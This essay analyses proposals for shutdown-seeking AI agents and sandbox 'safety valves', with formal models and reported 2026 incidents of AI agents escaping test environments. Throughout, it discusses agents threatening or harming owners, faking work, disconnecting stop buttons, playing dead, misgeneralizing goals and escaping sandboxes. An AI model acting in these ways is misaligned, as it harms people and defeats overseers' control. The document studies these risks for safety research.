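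A delay also can't deter a fake that nobody notices. To deter such fakes, the owners need to check the work well enough that one has less than about a 42% chance of passing.

Delays have no effect on an agent that doesn't discount time. It compares only the probabilities, 0.95 for the task and 0.9 for the alarm, so it does the task. If the alarm worked with probability 0.97, the agent would choose the alarm, whether the owners made it wait 90 steps or 90,000.

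In the table, this agent therefore behaves better as it becomes more patient, which is unusual. Once its discount factor is above about 0.9994, it prefers the task to the alarm without any delay. Thornley's third theorem linked patience to more interference with the button. Similarly, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that agents that want to stay on gain from confronting people only if their discount factor is above some threshold. It makes an exception for an agent whose reward is "pathologically constructed to prefer being shut down".

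But this holds only while the promise is more reliable than the alarm. Patience also creates a risk if the agent wants to stay off, because a patient agent has more reason to spend time making sure nobody can restart it.

### Failing safely

In their draft, Goldstein and Robinson dealt with manipulation briefly. They wrote that an agent that successfully manipulated people would shut down without doing significant harm, and its designers could start again with another one. In the published paper, they are more cautious and present the objection as a dilemma in which the agent is unsafe if its manipulation hurts people, and not much use if people keep having to shut it down. They add that manipulation is only one example. An agent that learned to hack might use the skill to annoy or frighten its owners instead of opening the safe.

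They answer that designers can learn from such failures what is wrong with the environment. When the picture-drawing agent is shut down for its disturbing images, the designers build a new version that is rewarded less for disturbing images than for cute ones. They argue that a critic could defeat the proposal only by showing that nobody can design an environment that works, which they doubt would be easy. They also suggest that shutdown-seeking agents that have passed inspection could help design environments for new ones.

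This sets the critic too hard a task. Anyone who wants to release such an agent needs an environment that works, and the lack of a proof that no such environment can exist doesn't provide one. How much designers can learn from a failure also depends on how bad it is. When a reader of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* asked whether the agent would bully its operators into shutting it down, one reply was that it could do so only if it understood its own situation, which the tripwire was partly meant to detect. Another was that bullying would be a fairly benign failure, but that people might keep retrying until the system failed in a different way, or it might fail catastrophically the first time.

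Goldstein and Robinson's example of a better environment is a "slow shutdown". After the agent misbehaves, its owners cut its computing power until it is almost off, leaving it too little to keep manipulating people or speed up the shutdown. This is the delay from the model, with the added benefit that the agent can't do anything during it.

The difficulty is that the effect of a delay depends on how the agent measures time. Suppose it discounts by its own steps of computation, and its owners have slowed it to a hundredth of its normal speed. A delay of 90 steps then lasts as long as 9,000 steps used to. If the owners instead use the office clock and wait the time 90 steps would normally take, the agent completes only about one step and loses almost nothing from the delay. Another problem arises if designers define shutdown as computing usage below a threshold, as the same paper suggests.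 The slowed agent must then use enough computing that it doesn't already count as shut down, but too little to cause trouble. Whether both are possible probably depends on how much trouble a small amount of computing can cause.

### Happy and sad shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson suggest another remedy in a note to their draft, but they left it out of the published paper. Designers could build one button for a "happy" shutdown and another for a "sad" shutdown, and give the agent the goal of reaching the happy shutdown and avoiding the sad one. Owners could then threaten a manipulative agent with the sad button. Goldstein and Robinson write that this might also help with agents that refuse orders or hurt people to get themselves shut down.

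Suppose a happy shutdown is worth 1, staying on 0 and a sad shutdown −1. In the model, the task then becomes the agent's better choice once the owners use the sad button in about 30% of the cases where they shut the agent down for alarming them. They don't have to wait before pressing it. The sad button also works on the agent that doesn't discount time. If alarming people gets that agent switched off with probability 0.97, a 2% chance that they will choose the sad button is enough to make it prefer the task.

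The sad button also brings back the original shutdown problem. An agent that has misbehaved and expects the sad button would rather stay on, so it has a reason to keep its owners away from the switch when they most need to use it. Making a sad shutdown worth 0 instead of −1 reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the agent would still lose its remaining chance of a happy shutdown.

The goal also becomes more complicated than just being off, although simplicity was supposed to be a reason to choose a shutdown goal. The program stops in the same way whichever button somebody presses, so training would have to make the agent care which button it was.

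### When the defense is also the concession

Readers of the draft were more worried about threats and violence than about deception. One wrote that arranging to kill thousands of people would be a sure way for an AI to get itself shut down. Another compared the agent to a person who provokes the police into shooting them, and saw no convincing reason why it would only threaten harm. Carrying out part of the threat would give people a stronger reason to stop the agent, as long as it could do more harm if left running. Severe harm would also work better than mild harm, although the reader thought the agent might spare enough operators to press the button.

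In the model, an agent that could raise its chance of being shut down from 0.9 to 0.99 by doing something more harmful would spend up to nine extra steps preparing to do it. Its goal does not penalize the damage.

A third reader replied that any AI whose goal depends on what people do has a reason to threaten them, so a shutdown goal isn't especially risky. The reader who had made the police comparison answered with an example of two AIs that threaten to blow up a building, one to get itself shut down and the other to get $100 for a staples factory.

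People who receive the staples threat will try to switch that AI off, which would stop it from making staples. Suppose it expects to make 10 staples if it carries on as it is, 15 if it gets the money, and none if it is off. If its owners pay with probability 0.3 and otherwise switch it off, making the threat yields an average of 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 staples, fewer than the 10 it expects if it keeps quiet. The shutdown-seeking AI achieves its goal whether its owners give in to its threat or defend themselves, because they switch it off in both cases.

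The deterrent works on the staples AI only while its owners can switch it off. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers an agent rewarded for making paperclips and notes that its threats are more likely to succeed if it first blocks access to the emergency stop button. With the button blocked, the staples AI keeps its 10 staples even if nobody pays, so the threat is worth 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10, or 11.5, and the AI should now make it. A shutdown-seeking AI has no reason to block the button, so its owners can at least rely on being able to switch it off.

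The same reader also pointed out that people can give in to the shutdown-seeking AI without having to trust it, because it can't carry out its threat once it is off, unless it has set a timer. Somebody who pays for the staples factory, by contrast, has to trust the AI not to blow up the building anyway. The reader counted this among the reasons to worry more about the shutdown-seeking AI, presumably because a threat is more likely to work if people can safely give in to it. The reader then left the discussion, saying that it might be harmful to go into such things on the public internet.

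### Giving in at once

The reader who saw no special risk in a shutdown goal proposed that people commit to complying immediately with any plausible threat. The AI would then be temporarily useless, but its designers would be under pressure to build a better-aligned one. In the published paper, the reviewer suggests that people who notice a takeover attempt can simply let the agent shut down. This applies the same policy to the most serious case.

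If people comply with the agent's threats, it has no reason to carry out the harm. A threat that takes one step and always works is worth 0.99 to the agent, while actually alarming people is worth 0.86. But doing the task is still worth only 0.35, so the agent will make a threat as soon as its owners turn it on.

If the owners switch the agent off only when its threat is plausible, the agent has to convince them that it can carry the threat out. If it threatens to break into a power station, the obvious way to convince them is to do it. If the owners give in to every threat, even an empty one, then typing a threat is no different from asking to be switched off. An agent that only has to ask is harmless but does no work, just like an agent with its own off button.

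The policy also conflicts with slow shutdown, which works by withholding what the agent wants, because an agent that expects immediate compliance doesn't expect a delay. Owners might combine the two by shutting the agent down slowly for disturbing pictures and quickly for real danger. The agent would then have a reason to skip the pictures and become dangerous. Any threat that is as reliable as the promise and takes fewer than 100 steps to prepare would be better for the agent than working.

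If the agent is still in training when people comply with its threat, and the training program counts the shutdown as a success, the program gives credit to the threat that came just before it. Over many episodes, this would train the agent to threaten people. An agent that confuses reward with value, as described in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, might even come to value threats for their own sake and want to stay on to make more of them.

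The owners can avoid this by turning the agent off at once, because they are in danger, but giving it no reward for the episode. It is much harder to say whether the agent would then learn to dislike threats in general or only those its trainers had recognized. After training, the agent's goal no longer changes, so complying with a threat teaches that agent nothing. But a company that always complies will get a reputation for it, and later agents may well know about it.

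So the policy is reasonable as an emergency procedure. It doesn't give the agent any reason to work, and it can lead to better alignment only if the designers find out what went wrong before they build the next agent.

### Keeping the agent in the laboratory

Goldstein and Robinson call the loss of useful work a "safety tax". If the loss is large, some firms will build more dangerous AIs without the safety measure, and even a few of these AIs could create serious risks. Thorstad uses the same term for the drawbacks of making agents easy to shut down, and argues that it helps to know how strongly agents would resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept those drawbacks.

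Goldstein and Robinson suggest avoiding the tax by using shutdown-seeking agents only in development. Designers would build these agents first, because they are unlikely to harm anyone, and use them to test the development process. Once designers trusted the process, they would build and release agents with other goals, such as making paperclips. The released agents would have no reason to manipulate their users into turning them off, and designers would have had many attempts at building a very capable AI instead of just one.

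They acknowledge that this gives up what they consider perhaps the biggest advantage of the proposal. The released agents don't want to shut down, so the tripwire no longer monitors them.

It's also unclear how much the tests would show about later agents. A process that has only produced agents that want to be off hasn't been tested on agents that want to stay on. The tests could show that a sandbox is weak or that training reliably produces the intended goal, but not whether a paperclip-making agent would resist its operators, because that depends on the goal the designers had changed.

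### Harm before the switch-off

In the cartoon that gave the Meeseeks idea its name, a man called Jerry sets the creatures a task that is too hard, and they decide that killing him would be an easier way to stop existing. Slime Mold Time Mold calls this bad for Jerry but good for everyone else, because creatures that would rather be dead won't take over the universe. Similarly, a shutdown goal limits what the agent does after it achieves the goal, but not what it does to achieve it.

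The disturbing pictures are a safe failure, since people can delete them and the designers learn something. Killing thousands of people is not a safe failure, even if the agent shuts down a minute later. Some harm also continues after the agent is off. A reader of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* imagined an agent that ends its existence by converting its operators to a death cult, which they then spread to the rest of humanity. Faked work can also cause harm after shutdown, on a smaller scale, for instance if an agent fakes the safety tests on a bridge and is off by the time the bridge opens.

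How much harm the agent does depends largely on how readily its owners switch it off. If they stop it at the first odd output, it never needs to do anything worse, but they also get very little work out of it. If they depend on it, they will put up with a lot before they switch it off, so the agent has to do something bad enough to change their minds. This would be more dangerous in a hospital than on a website that sells kitten pictures. The agent therefore has the most reason to hurt the owners who get the most out of it, unless it can shut down without them. Conitzer proposes giving persuasive systems a way to do this.

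## Which goal a reward for pressing the button would teach

An agent will open a safe or threaten its owners to get itself shut down only if it already wants to be off. Goldstein and Robinson suggest training this goal with rewards. The agent practises in an environment with a shutdown button and gets a large reward for every press. It will probably learn to press the button, since agents have learned to end their episodes with less encouragement. It's harder to say what the agent would want after training, because several goals would lead it to press the button.

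### Five goals behind the same press

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent learns a goal that fits its training rewards but differs from the intended goal in other situations. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

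*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, gives a formal definition of goal misgeneralization. Let R be the intended reward function and R′ a different one. The agent misgeneralizes if it behaves like a maximizer of R′ both in training and in new environments, but like a maximizer of R only in training. It must still be competent in the new environment, so an agent that got confused and fell into a pit wouldn't count.

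Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define a "training-compatible goal set". A goal belongs to this set if, in every state the agent visited during training, the agent's action is the best one for that goal. Suppose designers train the coffee robot in a practice kitchen that contains a shutdown button. The set then includes at least these five goals:

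| Goal | If a press no longer shuts the robot down | If somebody can restart the robot | If the robot gets a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being off | Looks for another way to shut down | May try to prevent a restart | Works only if work leads to shutdown |
| Pressing the button | Keeps pressing | Welcomes a restart, so that it can press again | Looks for a button |
| Shutting down many times | Repairs the button or finds another exit | Makes sure that somebody restarts it | Looks for exits that people will undo |
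| Receiving the reward | Keeps pressing only if presses still pay | Welcomes a restart if rewards continue | Does whatever pays |
| Pressing the button in the practice kitchen | Keeps pressing there | Presses again if it wakes up there | Ignores the button |

As Goldstein and Robinson concede, a robot that cares about the button itself has a reason to disconnect it, so that it can press the button without shutting down. Suppose each press is worth 1 to the robot, discounted by a factor of 0.99 for each step it has to wait. With a working button, the robot can press only once, for a value of 1. With a disconnected button, it can press at every step, for a total value of 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. The robot would therefore spend up to 458 steps disconnecting the button before its first press. If this robot learned to hack, it would open the safe as planned and then stay on.

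A robot whose goal is the reward is hard to predict after training, because the reward usually stops when training does. It might stop trying to press the button, or it might look for the program that gave it the reward. Training could also produce a mixture of these goals.

### Why restarts matter

Like the game-playing agents, the robot never experiences a final shutdown in training. Designers can't easily provide one, because they have to run the robot again to find out what it has learned.

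As a result, the training data is consistent with both wanting to be off for good and wanting to shut down as often as possible. If the robot presses the button now and every ten steps afterwards, and each press is worth 1, the presses are worth about 10.5 in total at the same discount of 0.99, compared with 1 for a single final press. A robot that wants many shutdowns therefore needs owners willing and able to restart it.

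How much the restarts affect a learner depends on what it remembers. A simple game-playing agent keeps its policy but has no memory of earlier episodes. The program also counts everything after the press as worth 0, so the agent gets no reward for causing or preventing a restart. An agent whose memory spans episodes would remember restarting many times after pressing the button. A language model could know about restarts without remembering any, because it has read about how people train models. It might reasonably conclude that "shutdown" means a short interruption.

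Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the shutdown goal deeper into the learning process by using the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied. This could help with the broken button, because if the robot receives a penalty of 1 at every step until it shuts down, pressing a disconnected button doesn't stop the penalties. Training with a few disconnected buttons would therefore discourage pressing for its own sake. This training wouldn't determine whether the robot wants to stay off, since the penalties start again in the next episode. The robot might also learn to want the penalties to end, which it could achieve by changing the program that imposes them.

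### Valuing the steps towards shutdown

If only pressing the button earns a reward, the robot has to press it by accident before it can learn anything. So designers might add smaller rewards for getting closer. These could teach the robot to value approaching the button for its own sake.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, analyses this kind of mistake. The paper distinguishes a state's reward from its value, which also counts the rewards likely to follow. Standing next to the button may earn no reward, but it has a high value because the press comes next. The mistake is to include some of this value in the reward function.

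The formal model has three states. In terms of the coffee robot, they are working in the kitchen, standing at the open cupboard that holds the button, and being off. The true rewards per step are 0 for the kitchen, −1 for the cupboard and M for being off. When the robot tries to leave the kitchen, it has a probability ε of reaching the cupboard at each step. At the cupboard it can stay or press the button. After one step off, it is back in the kitchen. It tries to maximize its average reward per step, and the best policy is always to move on, which earns

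ε × (M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

The faulty reward function mixes reward and value:

faulty reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value,

where β is the "degree of conflation". Rescaling the result or adding a constant makes no difference. Suppose ε is 0.1, M is 20 and β is 0.2, with all values measured relative to the kitchen:

| | Kitchen | Cupboard | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
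| Value | 0 | 15.8 | 18.4 |
| Faulty reward | 0 | 2.4 | 19.7 |

Under the faulty reward, standing at the cupboard earns about 2.4 per step, while always moving on earns an average of 1.8. The robot therefore stays at the cupboard and never presses the button. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result, when it could have earned 1.6.

In this example, the robot stays at the cupboard if β is above about 17%. A larger reward for shutdown makes the problem worse, because it also raises the value of standing next to the button. With M at 100, the threshold falls to about 12%. If the robot also has only a 1% chance per step of reaching the cupboard, it falls to about 2%. Theorem 1 generalizes this result. However small the degree of conflation, the agent will stay at the intermediate step if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

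In this model, being off is temporary, as it is in training. A permanent shutdown would be rewarded only once, so a patient robot would have even more reason to wait. If it discounts future reward by 1% per step, it will stay at the cupboard whenever each step there gives more than a hundredth of the reward for shutdown.

This kind of mistake can arise when a program learns the reward function from people's choices. Suppose trainers watch two short clips and prefer the one in which the robot walks towards the cupboard, because they expect it to press the button next. The usual method assumes that their preference reflects only the rewards within the clips. In the extreme case where trainers compare single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward is the value plus a constant (Theorem 2). The paper also describes agents that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned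 reward function. They climbed a ladder towards a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

The paper applies this to shutdown only briefly, without a theorem or an experiment. A program that rewards only the button press avoids this mistake. The danger arises when people judge the robot's progress or when designers add rewards for getting closer. Carelessly added rewards have caused similar trouble before, as when an agent learning to ride a bicycle circled its goal without ever reaching it. Designers can add such rewards without changing which policy is best, but they have to choose the form of the rewards deliberately.

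### A special case among many tasks

Gwern had a different objection. He argued that the training scheme wouldn't work at all for a generalist model like Gato, a single DeepMind network that learned hundreds of tasks, from video games to controlling a robot arm. Such a model would recognize almost at once whether it was in the environment with the button. It would press the button there and have no reason to look for one elsewhere. He thought an agent that had learned to obey orders would likewise treat a later order not to shut down as just another special case.

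General training may even discourage the intended goal. Suppose a model learns a hundred tasks, only one of which has a shutdown button. A model whose only goal was to be shut down would have no reason to do the other 99 tasks well, unless doing so ended the episode sooner. A model that presses the button in that one task and works normally in the rest gets all the available reward. Putting an open button in every task could produce a model that always quits early, as Jueng's agents did.

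Goldstein replied that designers can give language agents, such as AutoGPT, their goal in words. Some of these agents keep a written list of beliefs and desires, and their designers can add the goal of being shut down to that list instead of teaching it with a reward. Goldstein thought these agents were much safer than Gato, though he admitted that the details would matter.

Gwern answered that the language model inside such an agent is the same kind of network as Gato and learned in much the same way, by predicting records of behavior. A defender of the proposal said Gwern was missing the point, because the surrounding program also affects how safe the agent is. Another reader thought only the language model mattered.

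Goldstein's reply deals with the practice kitchen, since a written goal can apply wherever the agent goes. But designers could then no longer train the goal with a simple reward, which was one of the proposal's claimed benefits. The reply also leaves open how the agent will interpret the words. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an assistant whose owner asks it to get milk from the corner store. If the store has run out, the assistant might buy milk elsewhere, sell it to the store and buy it back. They expect future AIs to have more common sense than this, but don't think common sense alone can make them safe. An agent told to shut itself down could likewise start a copy of itself and then end its own program.

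### Shutdown in a new situation

Krakovna and Kramar prove that most of the goals that fit an agent's training would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assume that training picks one of these goals at random, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The proof takes any goal that makes the agent shut down in the new situation and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for being in some room where the agent can stay. The agent receives the reward for being off only once but the reward for being in the room at every step, so under the new goal it prefers to stay on. The new goal fits the training data just as well, because the agent visited neither state in training. If there are n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n / (n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid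 shutdown, which is at least 90% with nine rooms.

The agent has to be patient enough that repeated visits to the room count for more than a single visit. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, this holds for any room the agent can reach within 22 steps and then stay in.

The theorem treats being off in the practice kitchen and being off in a new building as unrelated states, so a reward for one doesn't affect the other. But a neural network that has learned to value a button in one room will probably value a similar button elsewhere, which the assumption of a random choice doesn't account for. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a shutdown-seeking agent that works outside its training environment, though it may seem to. It is still useful because it shows that training must teach the agent to treat shutdowns in different places as the same outcome.

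Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If every state has a negative reward instead, the agent receives it once for being off but at every step for being in a room, so the same comparison tends to favour shutdown. This is another reason to use the negative rewards that Goldstein and Robinson suggest. Thorstad argues more generally that formal results like this one support fears of a catastrophe only with substantial further assumptions.

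### When the environment changes only slightly

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, consider much smaller changes. They start with an agent that reliably shuts down in one environment and ask whether it will also shut down in a similar one. They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

Their first result is for agents that come close to maximizing a known reward function. Suppose every policy that scores within some margin of the best possible reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. Then in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average (Theorem 5.7). Two environments are similar if each state in one has a counterpart in the other with nearly the same rewards and consequences. The theorem also requires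 the safe states in the new environment to be clearly different from all other states.

The result fails without this last condition. Gunter and colleagues replace the off state with a near-copy in which an agent can try to wake up. Each attempt has a tiny chance of success and earns a tiny reward. The new environment can be almost identical to the old one, yet no near-optimal agent ever reaches a safe state. If the chance of waking is one in a thousand, an agent that keeps trying stays quiet for a thousand steps on average before it starts again. They call this "playing dead" and describe it as deceptive. But in their example the agent can no longer get from its task to the real off state, so it resembles a robot whose broken button puts it on standby.

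The theorem doesn't help designers find out which goal an agent has learned. It assumes that they know the agent's reward function, and Gunter and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't avoid goal misgeneralization. Whether two environments are similar also depends on the goal. For a robot whose goal is to be off, a repainted kitchen is similar to the original. If the robot's goal is to press the button only in a white kitchen, repainting the kitchen removes the reward, so the theorem no longer applies.

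The second result doesn't require a known goal. It covers agents with a fixed policy that responds smoothly to its inputs, such as a language model after training. For a small enough change to the environment, the probability that the agent eventually shuts down falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

1 / (1 − λ) × (1 + 1 / (1 − λ)) × (number of safe states).

Here λ is a number below 1 that measures how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it could still reach shutdown. The size of the change combines shifts in the agent's inputs with shifts in the effects of its actions.

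In the simplest case, with one working state and one safe state, an agent with a 10% chance of shutting down at each step has a λ of 0.9. The multiplier is then 110, so a change of size 0.0001 lowers the probability of shutdown by at most about one percentage point. If the agent has a 1% chance at each step, the multiplier is 10,100, and the same change could in principle lower the probability to zero. This is a problem for a shutdown-seeking agent because its designers want it to work for a long time before it shuts down.

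Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice, and that an agent could resist for a while or do harm before it shuts down. They also expect more capable language models to get better at telling tests from real use. Tests and real use would then look less alike to the model, which would weaken the guarantee. Gwern's objection similarly relies on a generalist model being able to tell when it is in the environment with the button.

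### Telling the goals apart

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers trained an agent with a reward for shutdown and then tested which goal it had learned. The closest work may be *CoinRun*, which looks at how an agent could learn several reward functions that all fit the same training levels. A similar study of shutdown would separate things that always occurred together in training:

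| Test | What the robot's choice would show |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the button | A robot that wants to be off gives up on it, while one that likes pressing continues |
| Add a plug that is closer than the button | A robot that wants to be off pulls the plug |
| Offer one button that leads to a restart and one that doesn't | A robot that wants many shutdowns chooses the restart |
| Pay the reward without a shutdown | A robot that wants the reward takes it and stays on |
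| Hide a button in an unfamiliar task | A robot that learned a special case ignores it |

Researchers could start with a test environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which an agent crosses a small warehouse to reach a goal and has to pass through a cell that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by taking a longer route and stepping on a button. Researchers could reverse the rewards so that the agent is rewarded for being stopped. In a later test, they could turn off the stopping cell and add a new one elsewhere. An agent that seeks to be stopped should learn to use the new cell, while one that seeks the old cell itself should keep going back to it.

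The researchers would have to stop updating the policy during these tests. Otherwise the agent could learn a new goal from the test instead of revealing the one it already had.

If a test shows that the robot has learned the wrong goal, designers can use the test to improve the training. They could include plugs and disconnected buttons, and reward the robot only when it actually shuts down. To deal with Gwern's objection, they could also put a way to shut down in every task, each behind a different barrier, so that the robot still has a reason to work but can't treat shutdown as something specific to one kitchen.

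More varied training can't rule out every wrong goal. A robot that wants the reward will always fit the training data, because it does whatever the training program rewards. Only a test without the usual reward could expose that goal. Permanent shutdown is also difficult to test. Researchers can tell the robot that a button is final and see whether it presses it, but a robot that has woken up after every previous press has good reason not to believe them.

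## Conitzer's shutdown safety valve

Conitzer sets aside most of the training problem. He assumes that developers can give an AI its goals in words, with shutdown first and helping its users second, and asks what surroundings would make such an AI safe to run. His answer, published in July 2026, is modeled on a boiler's safety valve, which opens at a set pressure. He wants the AI to switch itself off when its abilities reach a set level.

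With an ordinary off switch, people have to notice that an AI has become dangerous and then turn it off. Conitzer doubts that they will reliably do either, because a capable AI is hard to assess and its owners may want to keep the benefits. The valve doesn't depend on their judgment in the moment, because an AI that reaches the button has shown that it is too capable, and its goal is already to press it.

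### Two sandboxes

The AI runs in an inner sandbox and communicates with its users through a narrow channel, such as text messages. The shutdown button is outside this sandbox but inside a second, outer one. Developers deliberately make the inner sandbox only strong enough that an AI able to escape it would start to worry them. They make the outer sandbox as difficult and slow to escape as they can. An AI that escapes the inner sandbox can then reach a simple, fast and reliable button, but it would still have to escape the much stronger outer sandbox to reach the rest of the world. Goldstein and Robinson's locked safe uses the same idea with one barrier instead of two.

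Conitzer wants the AI to shut down quickly and "gracefully", with little effect on anything else, and suggests telling it that escaping from the outer sandbox is not the preferred way to shut down. Nobody can yet define "gracefully" precisely, so he hopes that research on AIs that keep their side effects small or reversible will help. He also suggests giving the AI the combined goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down. Pressing a disconnected button would not satisfy this goal, and neither would being shut down by an explosion.

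### An exit for each dangerous skill

An AI could be poor at breaking software but good at manipulating its users through the text channel. Conitzer would say the inner sandbox is too strong, because it holds this AI even though the AI should already worry its developers. He would therefore add an easy exit for each ability the developers fear.

For web access, developers could set up a public website and tell the AI its address. A single visit would open the inner sandbox or shut the AI down immediately. The website would work much like the one-request exit in *Self-shutdown AI*.

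For manipulation, they could write puzzles that test how well the AI understands what people believe and want, and open the inner sandbox when it solves them. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating the real users, so that the AI solves them first. Conitzer thinks the website might also cover manipulation, since an AI that could manipulate people dangerously could surely get someone to visit a web page.

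The right level of difficulty is hard to set. If any visit to the website counts, a search engine's crawler or a competitor could switch the AI off. Developers could prevent this with a long secret address that only the AI knows. But a chatbot needs little persuasive skill to get someone to click on a link, so it might be off within an hour. If developers filter the address out of every message, the AI has to persuade a user to piece it together from hints. That takes more skill, but developers would have to test how much more, and the answer would depend on the users.

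Developers could also seal the sandbox completely and read the AI's work only after shutting it down. Conitzer isn't sure even this is safe. The AI might suspect that somebody will look early and could leave something that tricks them into running the AI again outside the sandbox.

### The theorem

Conitzer describes an AI by its capabilities vector, a list of scores with one score for each skill. One vector is strictly lower than another if it is lower on every score. He assumes that for every dangerous vector c there is a strictly lower vector a such that:

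- (a) an AI with scores of a or higher can get out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) developers will at some point try out an AI with scores b, between a and c, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful;
- (c) that AI will immediately get out and press the button;
- (d) developers will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

From this he concludes that developers will never create a dangerous AI. He assumes, for contradiction, that they do create one, with scores c. By (b), they must have tried out a weaker AI first, with scores b. By (a), that AI could get out of the inner sandbox, and by (c), it did so and pressed the button. By (d), the developers then stopped creating stronger AI. An AI with scores c is stronger than one with scores b, so they never created it, which contradicts the assumption.

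The proof is short because the theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions. Conitzer calls the theorem informal and uses it mainly to show what could go wrong.

### An example with two skills

Suppose developers score AIs from 0 to 10 on hacking and on persuasion. An AI is dangerous if it scores 8 or more on either, and the inner sandbox opens for an AI that scores 5 or more on either. The table lists the hacking score first.

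| AIs that developers try, in order | Result |
|---|---|
| (3, 1), then (6, 3) | The second AI presses the button, and developers never build the (8, 4) they had planned |
| (4, 3), then (9, 5) | The first AI that can get out is already dangerous |
| (6, 5), then (8, 4) | The first AI presses the button, but developers go on to build a specialist hacker |

The theorem holds in the first row. For the dangerous vector (8, 4), the vector a can be (5, 2), and (6, 3) lies between the two on both scores.

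In the second row, developers skip the range where the valve would have warned them. The valve may still work, because the new AI can also get out of the inner sandbox and may well press the button. But a dangerous AI now exists, and safety depends entirely on what it chooses. The gap between 5 and 8 is meant to ensure that the first AI to face this choice can't yet do much harm if it chooses badly.

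The third row shows a loophole in the word "stronger". The specialist hacker is worse at persuasion than the AI that pressed the button, so it isn't stronger in every ability, and developers could build it without breaking (d). A real commitment to stop would have to cover specialists.

Suppose developers forget about persuasion and provide an exit only for hacking. An AI with scores of (3, 9) is dangerous and can't get out. But if they first try an AI with scores of (6, 7), it leaves by the hacking exit before its persuasion becomes dangerous. Conitzer points out that developers could get lucky this way even with an incomplete list of dangerous skills.

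Developers will probably have an incomplete list of skills, and they can't build an exit for one they haven't thought of. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that future models might have new capabilities and that he didn't know what they would be, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

Assumption (c) requires the AI to act on its stated goal, and testing whether it does requires experiments with real models. In Conitzer's example of how the assumption could fail, an AI trained to complete every objective it receives may put off shutting down until it has finished its secondary objective, even though its instructions tell it to shut down quickly.

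### Does progress leave time for a warning?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. The two models succeeded at nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the tests could barely measure their abilities.

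The faster AIs improve, the wider the gap must be between the ability needed to escape the inner sandbox and the ability that makes an AI dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can escape the inner sandbox once it can complete 9-hour tasks and becomes dangerous at 16 hours, and that developers try a new AI every six months. If the task length AIs can manage doubles every 8 months, an AI that manages 7 hours is followed by one that manages about 12, which escapes and presses the button. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the next AI manages about 17 hours and is already dangerous. At that faster rate, developers would have to make the inner sandbox escapable at about 6.6 hours to be sure that some AI escapes before one becomes dangerous, and they could not use any AI above that level.

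In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported a sharper jump in ability. In attacks on AISI's hardest simulated company network so far, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. A pass-or-fail test can make steady progress look sudden, and an easier lock might still have caught the older model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a British official cautioning that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

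The result also suggests that developers could be wrong to believe their outer sandbox has no way out. AISI hadn't planted a way into its simulated network, but the models found one.

Developers would also have to do more than test each new release. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, so an AI can pass the danger level partway through its development. Its abilities also depend on how much computing power it can use. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, and says this understates what models can do. An AI that stays in its inner sandbox during a short test might get out later, when a customer pays for a longer run.

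### Do developers stop after a warning?

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is probably the closest thing to a test of assumption (d). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, but this requirement is not a commitment to stop building stronger models.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted the large run on August 28 under new security requirements.

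In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1 with tighter controls, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses. The company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

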